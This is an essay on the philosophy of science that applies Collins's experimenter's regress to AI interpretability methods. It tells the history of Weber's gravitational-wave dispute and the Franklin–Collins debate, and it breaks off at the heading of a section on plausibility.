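# The experimenter's regress in AI interpretability, and how contested findings get settled

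## What interpretability researchers claim and how a scientific dispute can end

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A network's developers write only the training procedure. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, and almost nobody knows what method the network ends up using. Researchers who study its internal workings might report that one part detects cats, or that several parts together do addition. Such reports are hard to check because there is usually no independent description of the network's method to compare them with. The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar difficulty in physics, which he called the experimenter's regress, in which scientists trusted an instrument because its results looked right and trusted the results because they came from that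 instrument.

The word "interpretability" is loose. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) surveyed the literature and found aims and methods so varied that the word covered several distinct ideas. Lipton separated transparency (how does the model work?) from post hoc explanation (what else can the model tell us?), which may be useful without explaining the mechanism. Much of the newer work is called mechanistic interpretability and aims to explain the mechanism. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decisions as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This is a fairly demanding standard, and they think the field is still far from most of its goals.

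### Neurons, activations and features

A neuron in a network that sorts photographs is a single computing unit. It receives numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the products and, in one common design, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. That output is the neuron's activation on a given photograph. If the activation is 4 on a photograph of a cat's face and 0 on a photograph of a lawn, the obvious guess is that the neuron detects cats. Interpretability researchers would then call "cat's face" a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents.

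The guess can easily be wrong. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model studied in the paper, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If the neuron in the example is polysemantic, an activation of 4 could mean a cat or a car.

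A second neuron's activation may show which it is. Say a cat's face produces activations of 4 and 1 on the two neurons, and a car's front produces 4 and 5. The first neuron's activation is the same for both, but the two activations together distinguish cats from cars. On this view, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed ratio between them, which for cats is 4 to 1. Many researchers think that networks use overlapping directions to store more features than they have neurons. This hypothesis, known as superposition, remains in dispute.

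### What the tools report

A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input supposedly mattered to the output. For the cat photograph, it might show the pixels around the ears and whiskers in bright colours, because small changes there would affect the network's answer most. Each map concerns a single decision, and Lipton classed saliency maps as post hoc explanations. They are appealing because they might reveal when a network relies on something nobody intended, as networks often do. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it, and a good saliency map should highlight those fingers.

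A probe is a simple classifier that works on the activations instead of the pixels. The researcher records the activations for a thousand photographs with cats and a thousand without, fits a weighted sum that separates the two sets, and tests it on photographs she has held back. An accuracy of, say, 95% shows that the activations carry information about whether a photograph contains a cat, but not that the network uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem that probes detect correlations, which need not be causes.

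To use a probe, a researcher must already have a concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of searching without one. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of candidate features. In symbols,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the list of activations on one input, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is a number for how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the gap between the sum and the real activations. It also penalises the total size of the f's, which drives most of them to zero, so that only a few items are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion samples of activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ran from 512 items to 131,072, and they studied one of 4,096 items in detail.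 The items come without labels. Somebody has to look at the inputs on which an item is most active and decide that it stands for, say, Korean text.

Researchers who report a circuit are making a larger claim, that a particular subset of a network's parts and connections carries out one behaviour. They offer a wiring diagram and an explanation of how it works, which may be one that no person would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the kind people do on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as people would. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

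Researchers test such stories by interfering with the network, using ablation or patching. In ablation, the researcher removes an internal activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, and observes how the output changes. If the network's confidence in "cat" falls from 90% to 40% when she zeroes a neuron, that neuron was affecting the output. In patching, she replaces the activation with one from another input. For example, she runs the network on a picture of a car, inserts the value the neuron had on a picture of a cat, and checks whether the answer moves towards "cat". Both methods provide causal evidence that a probe cannot, but they put the network into a state it might never reach on its own.

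### What there is to disagree about

"This neuron detects cats" looks like one claim. A critic can attack it in at least three places.

One possible dispute is over the measured number, here whether the confidence really fell to 40%. A bug, a different set of photographs or another version of the network could each produce a different figure. Such disputes tend to be short, since a rerun will often show what went wrong.

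It is harder to establish whether the method is reliable, meaning whether numbers of this kind track what the researcher wants to know. Most of machine learning has a ready check. An engineer can test a translation model, for example, by measuring its errors on new text. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for an equivalent for their SAE and found nothing satisfactory. The quantities that training minimises measure how well the dictionary reproduces the activations and how few items it needs, but not whether a person can make sense of those items. The team did find that more training data made the features subjectively "sharper", but they judged this by eye, and a method tuned until its output looks meaningful will tend to produce such output whether or not it is reliable. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover structure from the activations that the network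 itself cannot access. They preferred the SAE partly because its design resembles the layer under study, so it should be about as powerful as that layer.

Two researchers can accept the number and trust the method but still disagree about what they have found. One may think that networks are in some fundamental sense made of features, while the other thinks that features are a convenient description people impose afterwards. Bricken and colleagues took no side, though they thought that the appearance of similar features in different models suggested some existence beyond any single model. More runs of the same SAE on the same network would not answer the question. Disagreement over interpretation is common throughout science. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, a study of how papers cite one another, repeats an earlier observation that researchers sometimes disagree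 over data and methods but more often over interpretation.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin divided controversies along roughly similar lines, into four kinds: controversies of fact, of theory, of principle, and mixed ones in which science runs into politics or morals. Controversies of fact become rarer as experiments become more precise. Controversies of principle, which concern the research's assumptions about method and about what exists, are the hardest to resolve. *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú 2005), an article on the long argument over whether saccharin is toxic, describes this scheme, though Vallverdú objects that the kinds seldom occur separately. The objection seems right, and it applies to neural networks too. A dispute that seemed settled at one level can restart at another, because someone who dislikes an interpretation can always question the method, and someone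 who doubts the method can ask for the measurement to be repeated with different settings.

### Ways for a dispute to end

McMullin, as quoted by Vallverdú, held that a scientific controversy exists only if substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. A controversy is thus a historical event, with a place and a date. On this definition, one stubborn critic cannot keep a controversy going alone, and a controversy can end even when the losing side is right.

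In "Scientific controversy and its termination", a chapter of Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific Controversies* (1987), McMullin distinguished resolution, closure and abandonment as ways a scientific controversy can end. In a resolution, the parties come to agree on the basis of the evidence. Interpretability has at least one small example. Li and colleagues found a network whose features apparently were not directions, and Nanda then found another way to interpret the network in which they were. Bricken and colleagues regard the apparent counterexample as resolved.

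In McMullin's sense, a dispute reaches closure when authority or circumstance ends it. The chemist Linus Pauling held that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. Some sociologists argue that the dispute ended because medical institutions refused to give Pauling a platform or allow further trials, and that nobody had disproved his specific claims. A doctor who thinks the two trials were sound would call the same ending a resolution. The label depends on how good someone thinks the evidence was, so people who disagreed during the dispute may well disagree about how it ended.

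A dispute can also end more simply, when people stop caring about the question. Late nineteenth-century physicists argued over the mechanical structure of the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through. After relativity, most physicists dropped the question, and nobody established which model was best.

Sociologists use "closure" more broadly than McMullin did, for the end of a dispute as a social fact, whether or not the evidence decided it. The broad sense is easier to apply, because anyone can see that a dispute has stopped, while the reason may stay arguable for decades. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, write in this tradition. They look for social causes of scientific belief and treat true and false beliefs alike, so they cannot treat McMullin's resolution as a separate kind of ending. A reader can reject that position and still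 use the two mechanisms they describe, because both explain how people in particular cases stopped arguing.

In rhetorical closure, a "crucial" experiment or "knockdown" argument ends the debate for the wider community without convincing the specialists closest to it. Collins called those specialists the core set, meaning the few people whose judgements in practice decide a technical dispute. Pinch and Bijker's main example concerns the shape of the Sun. In 1967 the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke claimed to have observed that the Sun was wider at its equator than from pole to pole. A flattened Sun could explain part of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and physicists counted general relativity's explanation of that anomaly among the theory's main successes. By 1974 theorists had published eighteen major papers against Dicke. Then Henry Hill made a measurement that contradicted Dicke's. The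 scientific press gave it wide attention, and afterwards people cited Hill whenever the debate seemed about to reopen. According to Pinch and Bijker, nobody explored the possible loopholes in Hill's experiment.

None of this shows that Hill was wrong, because an argument can close a debate rhetorically whether or not it is sound. For a long time, physicists answered David Bohm's 1952 version of quantum mechanics by citing John von Neumann's proof that such theories were impossible, though few of them examined the proof. John Bell later showed that it relied on an assumption that such theories need not make.

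Closure by redefinition of the problem instead changes the question being asked. Pinch and Bijker give the example of the air-filled bicycle tyre, which Dunlop promoted as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists on high-wheeled machines did not consider vibration a problem. The public thought the tyre ugly and laughed at it, and most engineers thought it a monstrosity. Then riders used it on the race track, where it outpaced all rivals. The cyclists and the public accepted the tyre because it answered the question of how to go as fast as possible, though no one had convinced them that vibration mattered. Pinch and Bijker add that nothing made speed the right question, and that a race track may be a poor guide to ordinary roads.

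They found no close parallel in the solar dispute, although they suspected that "moving on" from a problem or ignoring it, as happens in other areas of science, is related to redefinition. McMullin would presumably have classed some of those cases as abandonment. They tentatively attributed the difference to the number of groups involved. In the parts of physics and biology that sociologists had studied, one group, the core set, dominated. A technology has to satisfy makers, buyers and others who want different things from it, so redefining the problem is more likely to win over at least one group. If they are right, interpretability resembles the bicycle case more than the solar one. Some of its researchers want to know how networks work, while developers want to control and monitor them, and Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding already accepts practical success as an alternative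 to prediction. An argument over whether a feature is real can therefore turn into one over whether it is useful, which people can settle without agreeing on whether it is real.

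## The experimenter's regress and the gravitational wave dispute

Collins developed the idea of the experimenter's regress by studying a dispute among physicists about gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, announced in 1969 that he had detected them. Six other experiments found nothing, and by about 1975 almost every other physicist thought Weber was wrong. Collins interviewed many of the people involved during the dispute. In *Changing Order* (1985), he concluded that the experiments could not have settled it by themselves. The philosopher of science Allan Franklin studied the same dispute and thinks the physicists reached a reasonable verdict based on the evidence.

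### A laser that everyone could check

Collins contrasts Weber's detector with the TEA (transverse excited atmospheric) laser, which caused no such argument. A scientist named Harrison set out to build two of these lasers. He had worked with them before and knew the experts, but he still had great trouble getting his own to run. Collins took this as evidence that experimental ability is a skill that people learn mainly from others who already have it. A builder can follow every published instruction and still fail, with no way to tell from the instructions what went wrong.

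Harrison's trouble never became a controversy, because everyone agreed that a working laser produces a beam that can vaporise concrete. Harrison kept looking for faults until his lasers did that. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes, Collins says that here "the circle was readily broken".

The philosopher James Robert Brown doubted that we can learn much about experiments in general from this laser. It was a military device, and secrecy and rivalry between its developers could explain why it was hard to copy. Zuppone (2018) reports this objection in *The Experimenters' Regress*, a doctoral thesis on Collins's argument. The objection seems fair, but it weakens the argument only slightly. Collins needs to claim only that a competent person can follow the instructions and fail, and secrecy is not the only reason that happens.

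### The argument step by step

Collins stated his conclusions as numbered propositions, which Feiten collects in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of notes on the chapter. Put in order, they make roughly the following argument.

1. Doing an experiment well takes skill, and nobody can write that skill down completely. Nobody can therefore certify an experiment by checking it against a list of instructions.
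2. The only sign that the apparatus and the experimenter are working properly is that they produce the proper outcome. Collins is blunt about this: "Other indicators cannot be found."
3. When scientists search for something new, they disagree about what the proper outcome is.
4. They therefore cannot tell which experiments were competent until they know whether the phenomenon exists, and they cannot find out whether it exists without a competent experiment.
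5. Scientists do stop arguing in the end. Since the experiments cannot have stopped them, something else must have.

The third step fails for the laser, so there is no circle, but Collins thought all five steps held for gravitational waves. In that case, he added, arguing about who did the experiment competently is the same as arguing about whether the phenomenon exists. Deciding which experiments were competent also decides what the phenomenon is like. For example, if physicists had accepted both Weber's detections and the null results of critics whose bars responded to other frequencies, they would have "discovered" that gravitational waves arrive only in Weber's frequency band.

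Zuppone points out that Collins treated two problems as one. The first is a true regress, in which a second experiment checks the first, a third has to check the second, and so on. The other is the circle in step 4, where a good detector and a correct result each depend on the other. A test of quality that all parties accept could stop the regress, but it would help with the circle only if it did not depend on knowing the right answer.

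Collins also thought that confirming a result takes a different kind of experiment from refuting it. If a very different experiment gives the same result, the agreement is impressive because the two are unlikely to share a fault. But if it gives a different result, the original experimenter can blame the difference in design, as Weber did. A critic who wants to refute a result therefore has to copy the experiment closely, which brings back the question of whether the copy was good enough.

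### Weber's bars

Weber's detector was an aluminium cylinder about a metre and a half long, weighing about 1.4 tonnes, which hung from a steel wire in a vacuum tank. A gravitational wave should stretch and squeeze the bar very slightly and leave it ringing at about 1,660 hertz. Crystals glued around its middle turned the ringing into a voltage. According to *Bars and Measures* (Bartusiak, 2000), a chapter on the history of these detectors, even two black holes merging at the centre of our galaxy would change the length of each metre of the bar by only about a thousandth of the width of a proton. The motion of the aluminium's own atoms also shakes the bar.

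To separate waves from jostling, Weber set up an identical bar at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away. He counted an event only if both bars crossed a threshold within 0.44 seconds of each other. Some coincidences happen by chance, and he estimated how many by delaying the output of one bar and counting again. A real wave reaches both bars almost at once, so a delay of several seconds should remove the real coincidences and leave the rate of chance ones unchanged. Any excess of coincidences at zero delay is then the signal.

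Over 81 days from December 1968, Weber's team recorded 17 significant coincidences. Weber announced them at a conference in Cincinnati in June 1969, to applause. He later reported that the events peaked when the bars were best placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy. James Levine, who built a rival detector at IBM, wrote long afterwards that this pattern did more than anything else to persuade him and others to try the experiment (Franklin and Collins 2016).

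Weber at first said that the pattern peaked once every 24 hours, but the Earth does not block gravitational waves, so there should have been a second peak when the galactic centre was directly underfoot. Somebody in an audience pointed this out, and Weber soon reported peaks every 12 hours. He explained that his group had been folding the second half of each day's data onto the first. Franklin says in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010) that the effect later disappeared.

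Theorists were also worried because Weber was reporting about a thousand times more events than they expected. If the waves came from the galactic centre, each pulse used up roughly a Sun's worth of mass, and at one or more pulses a day the galaxy should have used up its mass long ago. According to the American Physical Society, Richard Garwin of IBM, who became Weber's fiercest critic, calculated that if Weber was right, the universe would turn all its energy into gravitational radiation in about 50 million years.

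Physicists did not at first treat this as the end of the matter. William Press and Kip Thorne, reviewing the field in 1972, suggested that the source might be closer than Weber thought, or that it might send out its waves in a narrow beam. They also allowed that it might be something entirely new. Einstein's theory had surprised people before, and rejecting every unexpected result on theoretical grounds would keep physicists from discovering anything they had not predicted.

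### Six searches that found nothing

Rival groups quickly built detectors at Bell Laboratories, IBM and Rochester in the United States, and in Moscow, Glasgow, Munich and Frascati. *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments*, published in Physics Today in October 1973, reported two of the null results. Garwin and Levine had found no signals in 18 days at 1,695 hertz, and J. Anthony Tyson of Bell Laboratories had found none in three months at 710 hertz.

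Weber said that Garwin and Levine's bar had a tenth of the mass of his own smallest working detector and that its temperature was poorly controlled. He told others that they had put their sensors in the wrong place. By Collins's count, Weber criticised all six of the negative experiments, and his own opponents criticised five of them. This is Collins's best evidence that no single null result was decisive. A physicist who found nothing could always wonder whether there was nothing to find or whether the detector was bad.

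Garwin and Levine tried to get around the difficulty with arithmetic. In *Single gravity-wave detector results contrasted with previous coincidence Detections* (1973), they started from Weber's own figure of ten prompt coincidences for every delayed one. To exceed chance by that much, the pulses would have to be so strong and frequent that a single bar should have registered them on its own, and theirs had not. They concluded that either gravitational waves had not caused Weber's events, or such waves were no longer arriving in similar numbers and strength in 1973. The second possibility left Weber's supporters a small loophole.

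The German and Italian groups in Munich and Frascati copied Weber's design closely, including the crystals around the middle of the bar. In one test they ran for 150 days, on and off, between July 1973 and May 1974. If Weber was right, they should have recorded at least one event a day, but they recorded none. Even so, Weber later cited the collaboration in print as the one other group with a significant number of coincidences. When two of its members, Peter Kafka and L. Schnupp, published their final result in 1978, they said it had long been obvious that Weber's pulses did not exist, but they thought the paper worth publishing because their experiment was as close to his as possible.

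### The faults in Weber's analysis

Most of the damage to Weber's case came from how he had processed his data. Garwin set out the faults in a December 1974 letter, which Physics Today published with Weber's reply under the title *Detection of gravity waves challenged*.

David Douglass of Rochester had found a programming error in Weber's software, which divided the data into records of 1,000 tenth-of-a-second slots. If one bar crossed the threshold in the first or last slot of a record, the program paired that event with the next one at the other bar, whenever it came, and logged the two as simultaneous. This error alone had created nearly all the "real" coincidences on a tape Douglass had, which covered four days in June 1973. Weber's group corrected the program within a week of learning of the error. Weber answered that his conclusions had never rested on one series of tapes, and that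 the corrected tape still showed eight events a day. He thought that computing errors had mattered in "the politics but not in the physics".

A mistake about clocks was harder to explain away. Weber had told colleagues about an excess of coincidences between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester that chance should produce less than once in a hundred tries. But one site's clock was on Eastern Daylight Time and the other's was on Greenwich Mean Time. Weber's group had assumed that they agreed, so the "simultaneous" events were four hours apart. Weber had in effect found a signal in data that could not contain one. He replied that he had never claimed this as a positive result in a journal or at a meeting, and that the excess was larger after the corrections.

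Levine showed one way an honest experimenter could get signals out of noise. He generated two streams of random numbers, cut them into 40 segments, and allowed himself three possible thresholds for each stream. For each segment, he kept whichever of the nine threshold combinations gave the most coincidences at zero delay. Together, the segments showed an excess of 258 coincidences, or six standard deviations, since the standard deviation from chance was about 42. In real data, that would look like overwhelming evidence. Nobody proved that Weber had done this, but Garwin wrote that Weber admitted his group would "try harder" when it failed to find an excess.

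In 1976 Weber published a defence, reporting that the excess remained when he varied the threshold over a wide range, with a significance of two to more than four standard deviations. If correct, this result would have answered the charge of tuning, yet Franklin found that no physicist tried to rebut it. He takes their silence to mean that Weber had by then lost all credibility on the subject.

### The algorithms and the test pulses

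The dispute over calibration began with a disagreement about software. A ringing bar produces a wave with an amplitude (how large the swings are) and a phase (when the peaks come). Weber preferred a nonlinear algorithm, which measured changes in amplitude, while his critics all used a linear one, which also measured phase. A pulse that hits a bar already in motion may shift the timing of the peaks more than their height, so the linear method should be better at detecting short pulses.

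Weber eventually accepted that the linear method did better on short pulses. But the nonlinear method gave the larger excess in his own data, and he inferred that real gravitational waves must come in longer pulses than his critics supposed. Franklin objects that Weber chose his method because it gave a positive result. That seems right, and it makes this a small example of the experimenter's regress, since Weber relied on the method to show that the waves were real and on the waves to show that the method was good.

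The critics ran Weber's algorithm on their own data and still found nothing. They also calibrated their detectors by testing them on a signal of known value. Tyson, for example, applied a set voltage to his bar and noted the response. The critics eventually persuaded Weber to calibrate too. Their detectors registered the test pulses with the linear algorithm, but neither Weber nor his critics could find the pulses with the nonlinear one.

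Franklin thinks this nearly settles whose detector was better. Collins disagrees, because the electrical pulse is only a surrogate signal, a known stand-in for the unknown signal everyone was looking for. Calibrating with it assumes what he calls "near identity of effect" between the two. Such an assumption is usually too trivial for anyone to notice, but by 1974 nobody had ever had a known gravitational wave to compare with an electrical pulse. One physicist objected that a push on one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar, and he tried to calibrate his own detector with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar.

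Collins thinks Weber blundered by agreeing to the test. Weber could have rejected the electrical pulses and held out longer. He could even have rejected the rotating bars, because their pull at close range differs from a wave from a distant star. In Collins's view, the argument over sensitivity ended because everyone agreed to treat the pulses as equivalent to gravitational waves. He writes that "it is the control on interpretation which breaks the circle", not the calibration itself.

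Franklin replies that the case is atypical. He argues that in most experiments the surrogate is clearly adequate, and that where this is in doubt, physicists work hard to show that it is. He accepts that Collins's questions about the gravitational wave case deserve answers.

Collins is right that logic would have allowed Weber to refuse. But Weber would then have had to propose a wave that made a bar ring in a way no known push could imitate, and that did so in Maryland but not in Munich. Any such proposal is a new claim that other people can test. Weber once suggested that a weak wave might release energy stored in his bar, making it respond far more strongly than the usual theory allowed. To test this, Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow spent two months feeding their detector pulses too weak to register, and none became detectable. They then sent in trains of five stronger pulses, reasoning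 that the first pulse in each train should use up the stored energy and leave less for the last. They saw no significant change in pulse height.

Weber's proposal of longer pulses also found little support, though accounts of the evidence conflict. Franklin says that Drever looked for such pulses and found none, while Bartusiak describes Drever's detector as insensitive to them. Kafka and Schnupp's result probably counts for more. They used a close copy of Weber's bar and applied both the linear algorithm and an approximation of Weber's. Neither algorithm showed any hint of a signal.

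### Two accounts of how it ended

In June 1974 Garwin confronted Weber at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Weber and Douglass were sitting in the front row. According to Inside Science's *The Man Who Might Have Won a Nobel Prize* (2017), Garwin offered to sit down if either man would stand up and admit the error. Neither did, so he gave his talk. In the discussion afterwards Garwin and Weber approached each other with clenched fists, and the moderator, Philip Morrison, raised his cane to keep them apart.

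*Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) treats Garwin's campaign as the turning point. Collins describes the negative results as essentially ambivalent until Garwin published the first unambivalent statement that Weber was wrong. Others then made their own statements firmer. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace". Collins also asked physicists how they judged the rival experiments. They cited, among other things, the experimenter's personality, the prestige of his university, whether he worked in industry, and his nationality. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish the validity of findings in this field.

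Feiten notices a gap in that inference. Scientists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones are available, just as people trust a friend's word when they could check for themselves. The interviews show what scientists relied on, or said they relied on, but not what the evidence could have supported.

Franklin, who worked mainly from the published record, gives a different account. The critics had exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They had also tried Weber's algorithm, searched for longer pulses and calibrated their detectors. Weber's work suffered from the programming error, the problem with the clocks and the suspicion of tuning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experiment in Physics* (1998), now co-written with Slobodan Perovic, Franklin says that the physicists made "a reasoned judgment", although they applied no formal rule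 about how many errors are too many. He also has some evidence against Garwin's importance. Two weeks after the confrontation, a conference in Tel Aviv held a panel on gravitational waves, and Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of one page in the 56-page published record.

Collins complains that Franklin misread him. He writes that Franklin seems to think he accused Weber's critics of irrationality and called replication impossible, but "I argue neither." Collins's claim was that the critics could have reached another conclusion without being unreasonable. This position is more defensible than the one Franklin attacked, and less alarming, because it allows that rejecting Weber was sensible.

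The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the early exchanges suggests. Serious doubts were widespread by 1972, and Douglass found the programming error in 1973, so Garwin's speech cannot have created the case against Weber. But it may well explain why physicists stopped hedging when they did, and why nobody answered Weber's 1976 paper. Franklin and Collins now say that their debate is no longer heated. They still disagree about historical method and about what particular people intended, but neither thinks that social factors play no part in how scientists come to accept results.

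*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes a middle position that seems about right. The experiments alone may not have settled the dispute, but physicists also had reasons to trust some experimenters more than others, and such reasons can be evidence. If an experimenter has reported a signal from comparing records made four hours apart, his colleagues have a reason to doubt the next signal he reports. So Collins seems wrong to include an experimenter's history of failures in his list of unscientific criteria.

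Weber died in 2000, still maintaining that he had detected gravitational waves. In September 2015 the far more sensitive LIGO observatory did detect them.

### Franklin's strategies

Franklin's general answer to Collins is a list of strategies physicists use to argue that a result is real and not a product of the apparatus. He took two of them, intervention and independent confirmation, from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The table lists his own examples and then shows how each strategy applies to Weber's case.

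| Strategy | Franklin's example | In the Weber dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene, and look for the predicted effect | Fluid injected into a cell changes its shape under the microscope | Delaying one bar's signal reduced the coincidences, which favoured Weber |
| Get the same result with different apparatus | Many kinds of microscope show the same dense bodies in cells | Other groups' bars showed no excess |
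| Calibrate on something known | A new spectrometer reproduces the known lines of hydrogen | The linear algorithm registered test pulses and Weber's did not |
| Reproduce an artefact expected in advance | The spectrum of an oil paste appears on top of the sample's | No clear counterpart |
| Eliminate errors and rival explanations | Faulty telemetry, lightning and dust could not explain apparent discharges in Saturn's rings | Weber ruled out earthquakes and solar flares but missed a programming error |
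| Point to a pattern that no fault would produce | The moons Galileo saw around Jupiter obey Kepler's third law | The peaks towards the galactic centre disappeared |
| Compare with a well-supported theory of the phenomenon | Two experiments put the W boson's mass close to the predicted value | Weber reported about a thousand times too many events |
| Use apparatus that rests on a well-supported theory | The electron microscope | Both sides used resonant bars |
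| Argue from statistics | Particle physicists began to demand four standard deviations instead of three, because they plotted so many graphs | Levine got six standard deviations from random numbers |

Franklin says that no strategy or combination of strategies guarantees a correct result, and that physicists use as many as they conveniently can. The philosopher Giora Hon has called the list eclectic and ad hoc. Hon is right, but this may be a strength against Collins in particular. A determined defender could explain away any one row of the table, but Weber would have needed a separate excuse for each row to explain away most of them.

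### The weakest step

Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, argue that Collins's regress repeats the ancient debate about scepticism. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus asked how anyone could establish a standard of truth without already having an agreed standard to judge it by. Collins called the comparison "delicious", according to the abstract of his reply on PhilArchive, but he has also pointed out that such forerunners wrote before anyone had the notion of a controlled experiment.

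The comparison with scepticism weakens Collins's argument to some extent. If the regress is only general scepticism about experiments, it applies to thermometers as much as to Weber's bars, and it cannot explain why physicists argued about the bars but not about thermometers. Godin and Gingras recommend the position of the so-called mitigated sceptics, who gave up on certainty but still thought some beliefs better supported than others. This is close to what Franklin means by a reasoned judgment.

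Modern particle physics also poses a problem for Franklin's argument, which relies on calibration being independent of the result. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, physicists calibrate their detectors partly with the same collisions they are studying. When a top quark decays, it can produce a lighter particle, the W boson, which in turn breaks up into two sprays of particles called jets. Earlier experiments have measured the W boson's mass, so if the jets' energies give a different mass, physicists correct their energy scale. They then use the corrected energies to measure the top quark's mass. This method avoids circularity because the value used for the W boson's mass comes from other experiments and does not depend on the result for the top quark.

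Measurements of the W boson's mass rely on earlier calibrations, which rely on still earlier ones. Boyd accepts this in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), but says that in practice physicists cut the regress short by adopting tentative assumptions, which later results can force them to revise. These assumptions are uncertain but not arbitrary.

Collins's claims that experimental skill can't be captured in written instructions, and that people searching for something new disagree about what they ought to find, look secure. The weak step of his five is the second, which says that the proper outcome is the only sign of a competent experiment. The Weber dispute contains several other signs. Douglass didn't need to know whether any gravitational waves were reaching the Earth to show that a program was pairing events wrongly, and Levine could use random numbers to show what happens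 when experimenters choose thresholds freely.

Collins's argument about the regress still has some force for the negative results, though much less for Weber's positive ones. Finding faults in Weber's analysis discredited his evidence, but it did not prove that the other detectors would have responded to a real wave. To show that, the critics needed the test pulses, which relied on an assumption that nobody could check directly at the time.

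Scientists can sometimes escape the regress without a calibration signal or an established theory. *Calibrating Chromatography* (2022) examines an early twentieth-century debate over chlorophyll, in which the botanist Mikhail Tswett defended chromatography, his new technique for separating plant pigments. The paper argues that Tswett had neither a theory of how the technique worked nor a standard calibration experiment, and that he showed it was reliable for chlorophyll by appealing to material facts that chemists already accepted. The mistake over the clocks counted against Weber in a similar way, since everyone in the dispute, including Weber, agreed that a gravitational wave does not take four hours to get from Maryland to Rochester.

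## Whether the regress applies to neural networks

A trained network is easier to study than a gravitational wave because it consists of numbers in a file, and anybody who has the file can read all of them. Researchers nevertheless work much as natural scientists do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls interpretability a "strange science" because researchers make observations, form conjectures and try to refute them, even though they study a formal system. They have to work this way because nobody designed the method a network uses. The experimenter's regress, which is an argument about experiments, might therefore apply to neural networks too.

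Rewritten for interpretability, Collins's argument goes roughly like this.

1. Interpreting a network takes judgement that nobody can fully write down. Nobody can therefore certify an analysis by checking that the researcher followed the instructions.
2. The only sign that an interpretability method works is that it gives the right explanation.
3. Researchers do not agree on the right explanation of a given network, since they are using the method to find it.
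4. They therefore cannot tell whether the method works until they have the right explanation, and they cannot get the explanation without a method that works.
5. If they stop arguing anyway, something other than the evidence has stopped them.

### Skill, and runs that anyone can repeat

The premise about skill is much weaker for networks than for lasers or aluminium bars. A researcher can publish the weights, inputs and program, and a critic who runs the program with the same settings should get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. Weber's critics had to build new detectors and then argue about whether these were similar enough to his, whereas a critic of an interpretability paper can often use the original network and program.

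Analysts still need skill to choose the inputs, the size of an SAE's dictionary and the labels for its features, and different analysts may choose differently. But most of these choices are visible in the code. When developers keep a model's weights private, outsiders cannot rerun the analysis and have to judge the reported result much as physicists judged Weber's.

Access to every weight also leaves some disputes unsettled. The weights determine what the network outputs on every input, so in a sense the complete explanation is always available. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes a trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how easily people can grasp it. The most faithful explanation is a full description of the network, which is too complex for anyone to understand. Any explanation a person can follow leaves something out, and researchers can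 disagree about what can safely be omitted.

### No answer key

Schuster and Boge use the name "ground-truth problem" for the lack of a correct explanation to check against.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. It describes a neural network that predicts diabetes from measurements such as glucose and body mass index, and uses four standard methods to score how much each measurement contributed to the network classing one person as diabetic. SHAP, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on artificial variations of the input, gave body mass index a negative score, meaning that it had counted against diabetes. Integrated Gradients, which uses the rate at which the output changes with each input, gave it a positive score. The methods define "contributed" differently, so the disagreement is partly about words.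 But a doctor who wanted to know whether the network had treated the patient's weight as a warning sign would get opposite answers from the two methods.

Attempts to grade explanation methods can reintroduce the circularity. One common test changes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. Rawal and colleagues object that many methods produce their rankings in much the same way, so the test may favour methods that share its assumptions. Their own test measures how well the top-ranked inputs predict the network's output across real data, without artificial variations. This avoids that circularity, but the test can convince only people who agree that an explanation should help them predict the network.

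The premise fails when researchers build a network whose contents they know in advance, because they can then check whether a method recovers the right explanation. A sceptic can still ask whether success on an artificial network carries over to an ordinary one, and Collins raised the same objection to the electrical test pulses. So the premise holds for most of the networks that people want to explain, but not for every network on which they can test a method.

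### Plausibility as the test

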